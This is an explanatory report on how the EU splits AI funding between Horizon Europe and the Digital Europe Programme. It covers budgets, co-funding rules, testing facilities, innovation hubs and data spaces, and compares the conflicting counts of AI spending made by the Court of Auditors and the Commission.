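# How the EU divides AI funding between Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme

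## The two programmes and the line between research and deployment

The European Union funds artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two programmes, which both run from 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe funds research and innovation, from basic science to the testing of prototypes. The Digital Europe Programme (Digital Europe) funds deployment, which means building, buying or spreading technology that already works. A university team with a new idea for spotting tumours in scans would apply to Horizon Europe, while a group of hospitals that wants to run existing software on shared scans would apply to Digital Europe. Each programme has its own law, budget and rules about how much of a project's cost the EU covers, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs large parts of both.

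### From the seven-year budget to a grant

The EU sets its spending ceilings for seven years at a time in a multiannual financial framework, which the member states' governments adopt with the European Parliament's consent. Within those ceilings, the Parliament and the Council, where the governments' ministers sit, pass a regulation for each programme. The regulation sets the programme's objectives, total budget and permitted forms of funding. Before anyone can apply for money, the Commission has to turn the regulation into a work programme and then open calls for proposals on the topics it lists. A work programme covers one or more years and also sets the money for each topic and the conditions.

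Groups of firms, universities and public bodies submit proposals in response to the call. Evaluators, often outside experts, score the proposals, and the highest-ranked ones get grant agreements until the call's budget runs out. A signed grant counts as a commitment, meaning the EU has legally promised the money even if it hasn't paid any yet. A proposal that meets every threshold but misses out for lack of budget can receive a Seal of Excellence, a label that helps the applicants seek funding elsewhere.

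The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the legal basis of Horizon Europe, makes grants the main form of support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the legal basis of Digital Europe, instead makes procurement a primary form, alongside grants and prizes. Procurement fits Digital Europe's purpose, which includes buying supercomputers.

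### Horizon Europe and its channels for AI

Horizon Europe is by far the larger programme, though sources give different totals for its budget. The European Parliament, in *MEPs adopt landmark research programme Horizon Europe*, put it at €95.5 billion, including €5.4 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery plan. The current figure, in the European Commission's *What is Horizon Europe?*, is €93.5 billion, after a mid-term review of the seven-year budget. The regulation sets a lower amount, €86.1 billion, because it excludes the recovery money and a €3 billion top-up (in 2018 prices). A further €9.5 billion goes to defence research under separate rules. The Commission manages the programme directly or delegates the work to funding bodies.

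Horizon Europe funds AI through several channels and has no separate AI budget line. The most direct channel is the cluster "Digital, Industry and Space", which has an indicative €13.5 billion for fields ranging from robotics to satellites. Part of the cluster's AI work runs through a public-private partnership with the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), a body of companies, universities and research organisations. In its 2024 replies to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, the European Commission counted more than 133 ADRA members and described the partnership as a way to structure EU support for AI research and track the projects. The cluster also funds research on trustworthy AI, where the Commission's aims include accuracy, robustness, reliability, safety, security and transparency.

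A second channel is the European Innovation Council (EIC), which has an indicative budget of €8.8 billion and supports young companies through a mixture of grants and equity investment. The Commission told the auditors that in 2021–2023 the EIC had committed or proposed over €440 million for companies "developing or deploying AI". This category includes companies that deploy AI, even though the EIC is part of the research programme.

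Horizon Europe also funds bottom-up grants, for which researchers choose their own subject. The European Research Council (an indicative €15 billion) funds individual scientists and their teams, and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (€6.3 billion) pay for researchers' training and mobility. How much of this goes to AI depends on who applies and who wins, so the Commission can count it only afterwards. Some projects in clusters devoted to other subjects, such as health, energy or farming, also use AI as a tool.

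### Digital Europe and its six objectives

According to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the EU had no programme aimed specifically at digital deployment before Digital Europe began in 2021, which left a gap in investment after the research stage, above all for large projects across several countries. The EU did have a smaller scheme for making public administrations' computer systems work together, which the Digital Europe regulation replaced, and it had supported telecommunications networks, but neither was a general programme for putting AI or supercomputers into use.

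The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) repeats an estimate from the 2018 impact assessment that Europe was investing €10 billion a year too little in AI. The programme's original AI budget of €2.06 billion comes to about €295 million a year, or 3% of the estimated shortfall, so it could never have closed the gap alone. At best it could attract money from other sources, and the Commission calls the programme's total budget "relatively modest" for its goal.

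That total started at €7.588 billion. In 2023 the EU's Chips Act, a law to build up European semiconductor production, added a sixth objective and raised the total to €8.168 billion, which the Commission usually gives as €8.16 billion. Each specific objective has its own budget line. The table lists these lines in millions of euros, and the 2025 column has figures only for the three lines that legislators changed again that year.

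| Specific objective | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Main manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supercomputing | 2,227 | 2,020 | – | European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking |
| 2. Cloud, data and AI | 2,062 | 1,664 | 1,761 | Commission |
| 3. Cybersecurity | 1,650 | 1,400 | 1,372 | European Cybersecurity Competence Centre |
| 4. Advanced skills | 577 | 507 | 483 | Commission |
| 5. Best use of digital technology | 1,072 | 1,002 | – | Commission |
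| 6. Semiconductors | – | 1,575 | – | Chips Joint Undertaking |
| Total | 7,588 | 8,168 | – | |

The 2023 amendment to the European Union's Digital Europe regulation cut AI funding by €398 million, almost a fifth of its line and more than any other objective lost. The amendment increased the programme's total by €580 million but allocated €1,575 million to semiconductors, with the difference taken from the other five objectives. The EU restored €97 million of the AI funding through a cybersecurity regulation in 2025. Added to the 2023 amounts for the remaining objectives, the 2025 figures exceed the programme's €8.168 billion total by about €45 million. The split between objectives is only indicative in law.

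The Digital Europe Programme also funds AI outside objective 2. That objective covers testing facilities and common European data spaces, but objective 5 covers the innovation hubs that help small firms adopt AI, and objective 4 covers AI courses. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also added to objective 1 AI Factories and the larger AI Gigafactories, which are computing centres for developing and running AI models.

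In 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI, a framework for national strategies and joint investment, and revised it in 2021. The political target for the EU's own budget was €1 billion a year for AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe together. Whether spending reached that target depends on how one counts. Even at its original size, Digital Europe's AI line could supply less than a third of the €1 billion, so Horizon Europe had to provide most of the money from the start.

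### Where research ends and deployment begins

Engineers and funders describe the maturity of a technology with a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. At level 1 of the Commission's version, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 2 they have formulated a concept for using it, and at level 3 they have shown by experiment that the concept can work. At level 4 the technology works in a laboratory. At level 5 it works in conditions that resemble real use, and at level 6 its developers have demonstrated it in those conditions. At level 7 a prototype runs where the technology will be used. At level 8 the system is complete and has passed its tests, and at level 9 it is proven in operation.

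Research, on this scale, moves a technology up from the lower levels. Deployment extends the use of a technology already at or near the top. It may involve a great deal of engineering, but it succeeds if more hospitals or factories use the technology, even if nobody learns anything new about whether it can work.

The legal definitions fit the technology readiness scale only loosely. In the European Union's Horizon Europe regulation, a "research and innovation action" consists mainly of activities to establish new knowledge or explore whether a new technology is feasible. It can include testing, but on a small prototype in a laboratory or simulated environment, which corresponds roughly to levels up to 4 or 5. An "innovation action" goes further and covers plans and designs for new or improved products. It may include piloting, large-scale validation and "market replication". An "innovation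 and market deployment action" adds the other activities a company needs to bring its innovation to market. Horizon Europe extends well up the scale by design, because its collaborative parts must balance lower and higher readiness levels.

None of the twelve definitions in Digital Europe's regulation covers deployment, and there is no readiness level at which one programme must hand over to the other. An annex on synergies comes closest to setting a boundary. In it, the European Union acknowledges that the two programmes converge on several subjects and distinguishes them by type of action and expected output. Horizon Europe covers research, demonstration, piloting, testing and innovation, including "pre-commercial deployment". Digital Europe builds shared capacity and deploys digital technology in areas of public interest or where the market fails. It is also meant to take up technologies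 as they mature under Horizon Europe.

Whether an AI project counts as research or deployment therefore depends on what the project is for. Official statements about how mature AI is seem to conflict. In 2021 the legislators listed it among technologies "sufficiently mature to move beyond the research phase". Three years later the European Commission told the auditors that it had mostly used research actions for AI because of the maturity level of most AI technologies. Both statements can be true, because AI is a family of methods at very different stages. A program that sorts invoices may be at level 9 while a robot that can safely lift a patient is at level 4.

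### Who pays the other half

The difference is clearest in the co-funding rate, the share of a project's eligible costs that the EU pays. Most Horizon Europe actions are research and innovation actions or coordination and support actions (such as networking and studies). According to the Commission, the rate for these is 100%. For innovation actions, the EU normally pays companies up to 70% and non-profit bodies up to 100%, though a pilot scheme lowers the rate for companies to 60% in some calls. In Digital Europe's work programmes, the private share is at least 50% in most cases, so the EU pays at most half.

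Take a project with €4 million of eligible costs.

| Rule | EU pays | Participants find |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe research action, 100% | €4.0 million | nothing |
| Horizon Europe innovation action by companies, 70% standard rate | €2.8 million | €1.2 million |
| Horizon Europe innovation action by companies, 60% pilot rate | €2.4 million | €1.6 million |
| Digital Europe, 50% | €2.0 million | €2.0 million |

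A partner responsible for a quarter of the work has €1 million of costs. Under the research rule it gets all of that back, but under the Digital Europe rule it has to find €500,000 from its own funds, a national ministry or a region. This may matter little to a large manufacturer, but it can affect whether a small firm or a public hospital applies.

One argument for the asymmetry is that research may fail, and when it succeeds much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, so few would fund it themselves. An organisation that installs a working system gets the use of it, so a full subsidy might only replace money it would have spent anyway. The legislators addressed this risk by requiring that Digital Europe's actions "do not crowd out private financing". The 50% rate is the Commission's usual choice, but the regulation allows grants of up to 100% of eligible costs and leaves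 the rate to the work programme.

### An easy case: cancer images

The Commission cites quantum technologies as one example of research passing into deployment, because Horizon Europe's research feeds into quantum computers that Digital Europe then buys. In cancer imaging, teams in five projects under Horizon 2020, Horizon Europe's predecessor, gathered scans and developed algorithms for analysing them. The European Federation for Cancer Images (EUCAIM), a Digital Europe project, builds on their work. It links collections of cancer scans in hospitals and research centres across Europe, so that doctors and developers can find the images and run AI tools on them.

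Suppose one of those research teams had trained an algorithm to outline prostate tumours, without knowing whether it would work. The team would have needed scans, computing time and a comparison with outlines drawn by radiologists, and would have produced a model with a measured error rate. This is a research action under the regulation. Making the finished algorithm available through EUCAIM involves different work, including connecting hospitals, agreeing terms of access, protecting patients' data and keeping the service running. This work produces a tool that people at many sites can use, and the organisations that benefit can reasonably share the cost.

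The case is easy to classify because the research came first, under its own grant, and produced something others could use. It would be harder if the algorithm did badly on scans from a newly connected hospital, perhaps because the hospital used another manufacturer's machines, and someone had to retrain it. The service would already be in deployment, but it would again be unclear whether the method works.

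## What Digital Europe buys in AI: testing facilities, innovation hubs, data spaces and skills

Digital Europe pays for shared sites where AI can be tested with real machines and expert staff, which few small firms can afford on their own. A team whose algorithm does badly on a new hospital's scans, for example, could use one to find out why. The programme also funds regional advice centres, schemes for exchanging data, an online catalogue of AI tools, and courses. The money mostly goes to the universities, research institutes, companies and public bodies that run these services. Firms that use them normally get advice, a test or a training place rather than a grant, with EU and national money covering all or much of the cost.

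### Two reviews and a late start

Most of the evidence on these services comes from two official reviews. The earlier one is the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition*, published in May 2024. According to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, the auditors assessed how the Commission had coordinated the EU's AI plans and reformed the rules between 2018 and 2023, how it had helped bring AI innovations into use, and how it had carried out AI research funding. For Digital Europe, they checked whether the Commission had set up the testing facilities, the innovation hubs and the tool catalogue on time.

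The later review, the Commission's interim evaluation of December 2025, covers all six specific objectives from November 2021 to December 2024. Two consultancies, Technopolis Group and Ramboll, carried out the supporting study, which drew on more than 100 interviews, five surveys with 1,756 participants, a public consultation, focus groups, case studies and a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission warns that it is too early to measure economic effects. It also lacks detailed data on the people and firms that use the services, because data protection rules limited what it could collect and funded projects had no formal duty to track users. The evaluation therefore provides better evidence of which services exist and how many people and firms have used them than of their effects. The Commission was also evaluating its own programme.

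The European Court of Auditors found that, by the end of June 2023, the Commission had launched the 151 hubs and four testing facilities planned for 2021–2022. But its calls for AI infrastructure covered only about 30% of the budget for objective 2. That is roughly the expected share for a work programme covering two years out of seven, but two and a half years of the seven-year period had already passed.

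The European Commission partly attributes the slow start to the late adoption of the Digital Europe regulation in April 2021, which delayed the first work programmes until November. A news report on Nordot also cites the late adoption as one reason why the auditors found that the new facilities had not yet achieved significant results.

In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission said that the AI infrastructures were "fully operational as of March 2024". Elsewhere in the reply, it said that the facilities, hubs, catalogue and data spaces were in different phases and would bring benefits over the following months and years. These statements can both be true if "operational" means open to users. The interim evaluation includes user numbers up to the end of 2024.

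The table shows the auditors' budget figures alongside those counts and the amounts in the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026), the last work programme of the current seven-year budget. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Instrument | Specific objective | First work programmes | Count at the end of 2024 | 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and experimentation facilities | 2 | 110 | 4 facilities, 311 users | 16 |
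| European Digital Innovation Hubs | 5, later also 2 and 4 | 321 | 151 hubs, 16,789 registered users | 272 |
| Data spaces | 2 | 437 | 7 deployed, 5 in development | 130 |
| AI-on-demand platform | 2 | 29 | launched | – |
| Advanced skills, all digital fields | 4 | – | 20,713 people trained | 110 |

### Testing and experimentation facilities

A testing and experimentation facility (TEF) is a network of sites where developers try out an AI product in realistic conditions after it has worked in the laboratory. The four existing facilities serve health, manufacturing, agri-food and smart cities (including transport). Consortia run them, and the participating member states share the cost with the EU. By the end of 2024, co-investment in the facilities had reached €189.7 million, above the 2027 target of €180 million.

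The agri-food facility offers more than 200 services for developing, testing and introducing AI and robotic products. According to the European Commission, the health facility's first service to a smaller company went to Median Technologies, a French firm of about 250 people that combines medical images and AI to improve cancer diagnosis. LNE, a partner in the facility, reviewed the firm's design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan to examine how it develops and evaluates its systems. The review found missing information, which helped the firm move towards certification. "Testing" here therefore includes checks of documents and procedures as well as trials in a hospital or a field.

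Only 53 of the 311 users, about one in six, were small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), although the programme set up its AI facilities particularly for such firms. The investment comes to about €610,000 per user. That figure will fall as more firms use the same equipment, but it shows how far capacity exceeded demand. The Commission had no data yet on how many organisations went on to build AI into their products or processes. Its target is 100 cases by 2030.

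The 2025–2027 work programme adds a fifth, cross-sector facility for generative AI and for fields that the existing four don't cover. The European Commission expects the products tested there to be at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. Only developers headquartered in the EU or an associated country may use it. The call closes in 2027, so the facility will do most of its work after the current budget period. Its operators must also plan for the end of EU and national funding.

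### European Digital Innovation Hubs

A European Digital Innovation Hub (EDIH) is a not-for-profit centre, or a group of organisations acting as one, that helps SMEs, somewhat larger firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. Every hub offers four services:

- testing a technology before the client invests in it
- training
- help with finding finance
- contacts with other firms, investors and experts

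National governments nominated candidate hubs, and the European Commission chose among them. The network opened in January 2023 with objective 5 as its main source of EU money. Besides the 151 hubs with Digital Europe grants, the Commission counts 76 that hold a Seal of Excellence and run on national or regional funds. About nine in ten of the 151 offer AI services, but they also help with other digital technology, so not all of the hubs' budget is AI spending.

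The best-known figures on the hubs come from the European Commission's summary of the interim evaluation, which reports "over 29 000 services to over 54 600 companies". That would mean almost half the companies received no service. But in a footnote to the full evaluation, the Commission breaks the total down into 15,062 SMEs and 1,727 public organisations that had registered with a hub, plus an estimated 38,700 organisations that took part in networking events. (The parts add up to about 900 more than the total.) If the 29,000 services went to the 16,789 registered organisations, each received one or two on average, which is plausible.

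The target is for 191,400 businesses and public bodies to have used the hubs by 2027. At the end of 2024, after two years of operation, the network had reached 29% of that target based on the published total, or 9% counting only registered users.

Users estimated that the services were worth between €8,000 and €15,300 per organisation, but nobody has yet measured the effect on productivity. The Commission's other main evidence is a questionnaire on digital maturity that clients fill in before and after working with a hub. Scores rose for 90% of firms, and the largest relative gain, 35%, was in AI adoption and automation. Some of these firms would probably have progressed anyway, since the share of all EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024.

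MindChip, an Estonian maker of robotic vessels, needed a reliable way for its boats to detect other vessels and buoys. Its local innovation hub, AI & Robotics Estonia, worked with it to train an AI model on images from four cameras, and the system now detects small boats at 100 to 150 metres. The European Commission credits the project with turnover growth of 13–30%, though it is unclear from a single success story how much of this the hub caused. The hub also helped the firm obtain other public money and put it in touch with AI centres in Hamburg and the northern Netherlands.

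For 2025–2027, the European Commission has moved the hubs into the AI chapter of the work programme and funds them from objectives 2, 4 and 5. Of the €272.2 million, €249.2 million is for three-year grants to the existing network, for which hubs compete only with others in their own country. In return, the hubs must put more weight on AI, run a "first-line AI help desk" and refer clients to testing facilities, AI Factories and other EU services. The Commission will count these referrals as one measure of each hub's performance.

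### Data spaces and the AI-on-demand platform

Data spaces received the largest share of the early AI money, about €437 million. In a common European data space, organisations in one sector agree on rules and technical standards so that they can use each other's data without negotiating everything each time. According to the European Commission, seven were in place by the end of 2024: cultural heritage, health, language, mobility, media, manufacturing and smart communities. Those for energy, tourism, skills, agriculture and the Green Deal (the EU's environmental programme) were still in development.

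The cancer-imaging project EUCAIM is part of the health work. Its public catalogue lists 46 datasets with 200,000 images from around 20,000 patients, covering nine types of cancer. Developers can use the catalogue to see what data exists, and the hospitals and research centres that hold the images get technical and legal help to provide access securely. The Commission has also developed Simpl, shared software for running data spaces and linking cloud services. Simpl's budget is €156 million, more than the EU's initial budget for all four testing facilities, and its first version reached the data spaces only in late 2024.

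The health data space had 77 users by then, mostly research organisations and hospitals. Digital Europe is a deployment programme, but these early users give little evidence of commercial use so far. This is not necessarily a failure, because AI developers need data before they have a product.

The legal groundwork was also late. When the European Court of Auditors examined the EU's data policy, some countries had not yet named the authorities that would oversee data sharing, and the Commission still had to approve technical specifications for data spaces. An earlier support centre for data sharing offered only an inactive blog, and the website of its successor, the Data Spaces Support Centre, was still under construction. The 2025–2027 work programme gives the new centre a further €10 million. The €129.9 million for data also includes €22.5 million for genomic data and €9 million for manufacturing.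 The Commission now presents the data spaces as a source of training data for users of the AI Factories.

The AI-on-demand platform is a much smaller purchase, with about €29 million from Objective 2. It is an online catalogue where researchers, firms and public bodies can find AI tools, datasets and expertise, and it is meant to transfer knowledge from AI researchers to business and government. In 2024 the European Commission said that the platform offered more than 193,510 "AI assets". That figure measures the catalogue's size, but a long catalogue is useful only if a firm without AI specialists can find the right item and make it work.

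### Skills

Objective 4 pays universities and training providers to create courses. By the end of 2024 the European Commission had committed €215 million, and the projects had produced 52 master's programmes and 530 short courses. They had trained 20,713 people, about a third of the 65,000 planned by 2027. These totals cover cybersecurity, semiconductors, robotics and other digital fields as well as AI, so they can't be used to count AI specialists.

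The courses differ in depth. ManagiDiTH offers a joint master's degree in the digital transformation of healthcare from universities in Portugal, Greece and Finland, with over 180 students enrolled. REBOOT gave more than 2,000 manufacturing employees short courses on subjects from basic programming to AI for managers. In the supporting study, individuals valued their training at €656 to €1,015 beyond what they had paid, and SMEs at €6,500 to €14,400. The Commission had no data yet on whether graduates found better jobs.

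The current work programme allocates €109.5 million to skills and provides for four academies, in quantum technology, semiconductors, virtual worlds and generative AI. The four academies share calls worth €27 million in 2025 and €9 million in 2027. The European Commission wants the AI Skills Academy to develop short courses and modules that universities can add to their degrees, for students and for staff in small firms and public bodies.

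### Help with the AI Act

Digital Europe also helps carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission said the programme supports work on cross-border regulatory sandboxes, helps innovators comply with the law, and provides expertise and infrastructure to the national bodies that enforce it. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a firm while the firm develops and tests an AI system.

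The current work programme gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes. Authorities may send participants to a testing facility, and the new cross-sector facility must make its equipment available, as far as possible, to sandboxes that lack their own. The hubs' help desks offer only basic information on complying with the Act and point firms to further guidance.

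### One firm's route

Suppose a company of fifteen people has built a weeding robot. Its cameras and AI model can distinguish sugar beet from weeds in the company's own greenhouse, but nobody knows how well the robot will work in mud, in low sun or with a different variety of beet.

The company goes to its regional hub, where staff assess its digital maturity, let it try better cameras before it buys any, and look for a public or private investor. The help desk outlines what the AI Act may require. If the hub specialises in factories, it can bring in another with farming expertise, even from another country.

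The hub then refers the company to the agri-food testing facility. Engineers there run the robot in real fields and record how many weeds it misses and how many beet plants it destroys. The company can use the results to improve the model or to convince a buyer. If the company is unsure how the law applies, it can ask to join a national sandbox, which may use the same facility for its tests. It might also take a ready-made tool from the AI-on-demand platform, send an employee on a short course and, once the agricultural data space is running, look there for more crop images. Afterwards the hub reassesses the company's digital maturity.

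Each step exists or is in preparation, but there is little evidence that firms follow the whole route. MindChip's case starts at a hub and leads to other AI centres, while Median's involves a testing facility. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors said that the interplay between the support measures had yet to be demonstrated. The new referral counts should show whether firms move from one service to the next.

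### The last work programme and its cuts

The European Commission has amended the 2025–2027 work programme twice. In October 2025 it cut the budgets of several actions and cancelled two strands of work to free money for "emerging digital priorities". It cited its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published that April, which aims to make the EU a global leader in AI. The Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) two days after the amendment, and amended the work programme again in March 2026.

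After these changes the AI chapter totals €672.3 million. The hubs are its largest item, followed by data spaces and by Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet for simulating weather and climate, at €120 million. Cloud services get €62.9 million. That leaves €87.3 million, 13% of the chapter, for generative AI, AI in health and test beds for virtual worlds.

Some of this €87.3 million pays for AI systems rather than testing facilities or advice. The European Commission has set aside €21 million for three or four pilots in which public administrations buy and adapt generative AI, for example to answer citizens' questions or simplify official procedures. The administrations must match the EU's contribution and choose models from European developers. Another €9 million will go to trials of AI-based image screening in medical centres.

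Digital Europe also buys stakes in young companies through venture capital funds, with a guarantee from InvestEU, the EU's investment programme. By the end of 2024, the European Commission had committed €83.6 million to seven funds, which had backed 38 organisations, most of them working in AI. When the Commission completed the evaluation, there was still little detailed information on where such investments end up.

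## How the two AI budgets compare

Horizon Europe spends more on AI than Digital Europe by any reasonable count, but Digital Europe's share of the total ranges from less than 10% to about 30%, depending on which projects are classed as AI and at what stage the money is counted.

One can count the money a regulation sets aside for seven years, the money the Commission offers in calls, or the money in signed grants. The same euros can reach each stage in a different year. For example, legislators might reserve €20 million in 2021, the Commission might offer it in a call in 2022, and the winners might sign their grant agreement in 2023. The €20 million would then appear in a count of calls from 2021–2022 but not in a count of grants signed in those years. Some money may never reach a signed grant, for example when a call attracts too few good proposals.

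### Money set aside in law

Horizon Europe has no AI line to compare with Digital Europe's original €2.1 billion for cloud, data and AI, and that line isn't really an AI budget. In the first main work programme, the European Court of Auditors counted €576 million for AI facilities under this objective, but 76% of it was for data spaces, which have many uses besides AI. Three other lines fund the innovation hubs, AI courses and supercomputers. Adding them to the €2.1 billion gives €5.9 billion at the original amounts, but that total also includes online public services, internet safety centres and cybersecurity degrees, so Digital Europe's AI budget is an unknown part of it.

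*Update of Mapping of EU funds to Digital Decade targets 2021-2027* (Torrecillas Jodar and Nepelski, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, estimates such amounts from the planned budgets of five EU funds. It gives each budget category a digital weight of 0%, 40% or 100%. It then applies a second weight, on the same scale, for how directly the category supports the Digital Decade targets, the EU's 2030 goals for digital skills, infrastructure, business and public services, and divides the result among 15 targets. A €10 million research topic weighted 40% at both steps counts as €1.6 million. If half of that fits the target for businesses' use of AI, the topic adds €0.8 million to that target.

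By this method, Horizon Europe has €17.7 billion of digital spending and Digital Europe has €8.1 billion, or 31% of the combined total. When Torrecillas Jodar and Nepelski counted only money that directly supports the targets, Horizon Europe had €8.1 billion and Digital Europe had €6.9 billion, or 46%. Both percentages somewhat overstate Digital Europe's share for the seven-year period, because the Horizon Europe data stop at 2025 and the Digital Europe data run to 2027. The figures also cover all digital technology, not only AI.

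For AI alone, Torrecillas Jodar and Nepelski assigned €10.7 billion from the five funds to businesses' use of the technology. They included AI research because firms may eventually use what it produces. This makes sense for tracking progress towards a target, but it combines research with deployment, so readers can't tell from the total how the two programmes divide the work.

### Two counts of the same two years

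The European Court of Auditors counted signed grants by searching the Commission's records for projects with terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning" in their titles. It found €1.4 billion for 2021–2022. About €1.0 billion came from Horizon Europe, €0.2 billion from Digital Europe, and €0.2 billion from Horizon 2020, the previous research programme. At the Coordinated Plan's rate of €1 billion a year, the total should have been €2 billion, which is €600 million more.

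The auditors mainly blamed the late adoption of Horizon Europe, which left time to sign very few AI grants in 2021. In Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the think tank CEPS, suspected that another cause was a lack of EU staff able to carry out its ambitions. Spending still grew. The auditors had found the same total, €1.4 billion, for the three years 2018–2020, so the yearly average rose from about €470 million to €700 million.

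In its reply, the European Commission reported that Horizon Europe and Digital Europe had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in their 2021–2022 calls. The Commission found that funding was over 50% above the target, whereas the auditors had found that it was 30% below the same target.

Part of the gap comes from how each side identified AI. The Commission tagged Horizon Europe projects after examining how they use AI. These tags can pick up projects whose titles don't mention AI. BioMonitor4CAP, for example, monitors biodiversity on farmland, and the Commission lists AI among its methods. In Digital Europe, the title "European Federation for Cancer Images" contains none of the three terms that the auditors gave as examples, although the project helps developers find images for AI. Tags can also inflate a total if a project that uses only a little AI is counted in full. The Commission did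 not explain how it treated such cases.

Timing explains another part of the gap, since a 2022 call may lead to grants in 2023. The two counts also cover different programmes. The auditors' total includes Horizon 2020. Without it, their total is about €1.2 billion, and the gap for the same two programmes is more than €1.8 billion. A search of grants also misses procurement. According to the European Commission's interim evaluation, procurement and other non-grant instruments made up 42% of Digital Europe's commitments by the end of 2024, and 23% of those for cloud, data and AI.

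Even within the audit, the amount of AI funding depends heavily on whether planned spending or signed grants are counted. The first work programme planned €576 million for AI facilities under the cloud, data and AI objective alone, but the auditors' search found only about €200 million in signed AI grants across all of Digital Europe.

Some of the gap cannot be explained. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had set up AI tagging only for Horizon Europe, yet the €3 billion covers both programmes. The Commission did not show how it had counted Digital Europe's part or how large that part was. It also described the money as "allocated" in one passage and "mobilised in the calls" in another. Neither the Court nor the Commission gave a figure on the other's basis, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from grants being signed later and how much from different definitions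 of AI funding. Separating the two would require applying both the title search and the tags to every grant from the 2021–2022 calls, including those signed later.

Until then, the €1.4 billion figure probably underestimates EU support for AI, because a title search misses so much. The €3 billion figure probably overstates what the EU had promised to projects by the end of 2022.

### Digital Europe's share

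Digital Europe's €0.2 billion was 14% of the AI grants that the auditors found. They rounded their figures to the nearest €100 million, so the share could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

Digital Europe's role appears larger in the original plan. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission intended in 2021 to put €7 billion into AI through the two programmes over seven years. The €2.1 billion originally budgeted for Digital Europe's cloud, data and AI objective would be 30% of that. This share assumes that the EU spends exactly €7 billion, that everything under that objective is AI, and that nothing under the other objectives is. After a cut in 2023 and a partial restoration in 2025, the objective's budget is about a quarter of €7 billion. But the auditors understood the plan to include supercomputers, which have their own budget line, and counting some of that money would raise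 the share again.

The title search therefore doesn't show that Digital Europe received only half of its planned share in 2021–2022. Digital Europe's first work programmes came out five months after Horizon Europe's, and the search probably missed more of its projects because many of them build data services or help firms with several technologies.

Counting the full cost of projects instead of the EU's contribution also changes Digital Europe's share. By the end of 2024, the European Commission was covering 55% of the cost of Digital Europe's grant projects, compared with 91% in Horizon Europe's "Digital, Industry and Space" cluster. If these rates applied to the AI grants of 2021–2022, Digital Europe's €0.2 billion would have supported about €360 million of work and the research programmes' €1.2 billion about €1.3 billion, making Digital Europe's share roughly 22%. Companies paid only 12%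 of the cost of Digital Europe's grant projects, so most of the matching money came from other participants, some of it from national and regional budgets.

### Commitments up to the end of 2024

Later figures for Digital Europe are more complete because they include procurement. The table gives the European Commission's commitments at the end of 2024, in millions of euros and as a percentage of each line's 2023 budget.

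| Specific objective | Committed | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supercomputing | 598 | 30% |
| 2. Cloud, data and AI | 598 | 36% |
| 3. Cybersecurity | 526 | 38% |
| 4. Advanced skills | 215 | 42% |
| 5. Best use of digital technology | 737 | 74% |
| 6. Semiconductors | 264 | 17% |
| Not assigned to one objective | 78 | – |
| Total | 3,016 | 37% |

After four of the seven years, the Commission had committed just over a third of the money for cloud, data and AI. The objective that funds most of the hubs had committed a much larger share of its budget.

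The European Commission says Horizon Europe invested €6.4 billion in AI over the same four years. Digital Europe's €598 million for cloud, data and AI is 9% of the two programmes' combined total. Including everything under supercomputing, skills and best use of digital technology raises Digital Europe's figure to €2.1 billion, or 25%, but much of that money has little to do with AI. The Commission does not define "invested", so the Horizon Europe figure may include money offered but not yet committed.

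### The budgets for 2025 to 2027

Horizon Europe's work programme for 2025 is worth €7.3 billion. The European Commission's *EU invests €7.3 billion from Horizon Europe to enhance its competitiveness* (2025) estimates that €1.6 billion of this, or 22%, is for topics that encourage the development of AI. About €0.7 billion of that €1.6 billion is for AI in science. Any use of AI in projects on other topics would add to the total.

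Digital Europe's main work programme has €1.3 billion for all fields over 2025–2027, less than Horizon Europe's AI topics are worth in a single year. But the €1.3 billion leaves out money that Digital Europe spends through other bodies. The European Commission has assigned another €820 million to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which buys the supercomputers for the AI Factories. Including this and the contributions to cybersecurity and semiconductors, Digital Europe has €3.2 billion left for the period.

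The next table brings together the main comparisons, in billions of euros.

| What is counted | Digital Europe | Research programmes | Digital Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 2021–2027 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 30% |
| Signed AI grants, 2021–2022 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Cloud, data and AI against Horizon Europe's AI investment, 2021–2024 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 9% |
| Four Digital Europe objectives against the same investment | 2.1 | 6.4 | 25% |
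| One year of Digital Europe's AI chapter against Horizon Europe's AI topics for 2025 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 12% |

The last row uses a third of the AI chapter's €672 million for 2025–2027, which is not all for AI.

For 2026, the European Commission has €422 million for Digital Europe's main work programme and €288 million for the supercomputing body. On the research side there are only partial figures:

- The main Horizon Europe work programme for 2026–2027 totals €14 billion and includes a €90 million call for AI in science, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025).
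- Two calls that opened in January offer €307 million for AI and related technologies. In CEPIC's *EU invests over €307 million into artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026), the largest part is €222 million for trustworthy AI, data services and the EU's strategic autonomy, but the fields it covers include quantum technology and photonics.
- Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for digital research funding, gives an indicative €678 million for digital topics over both years.

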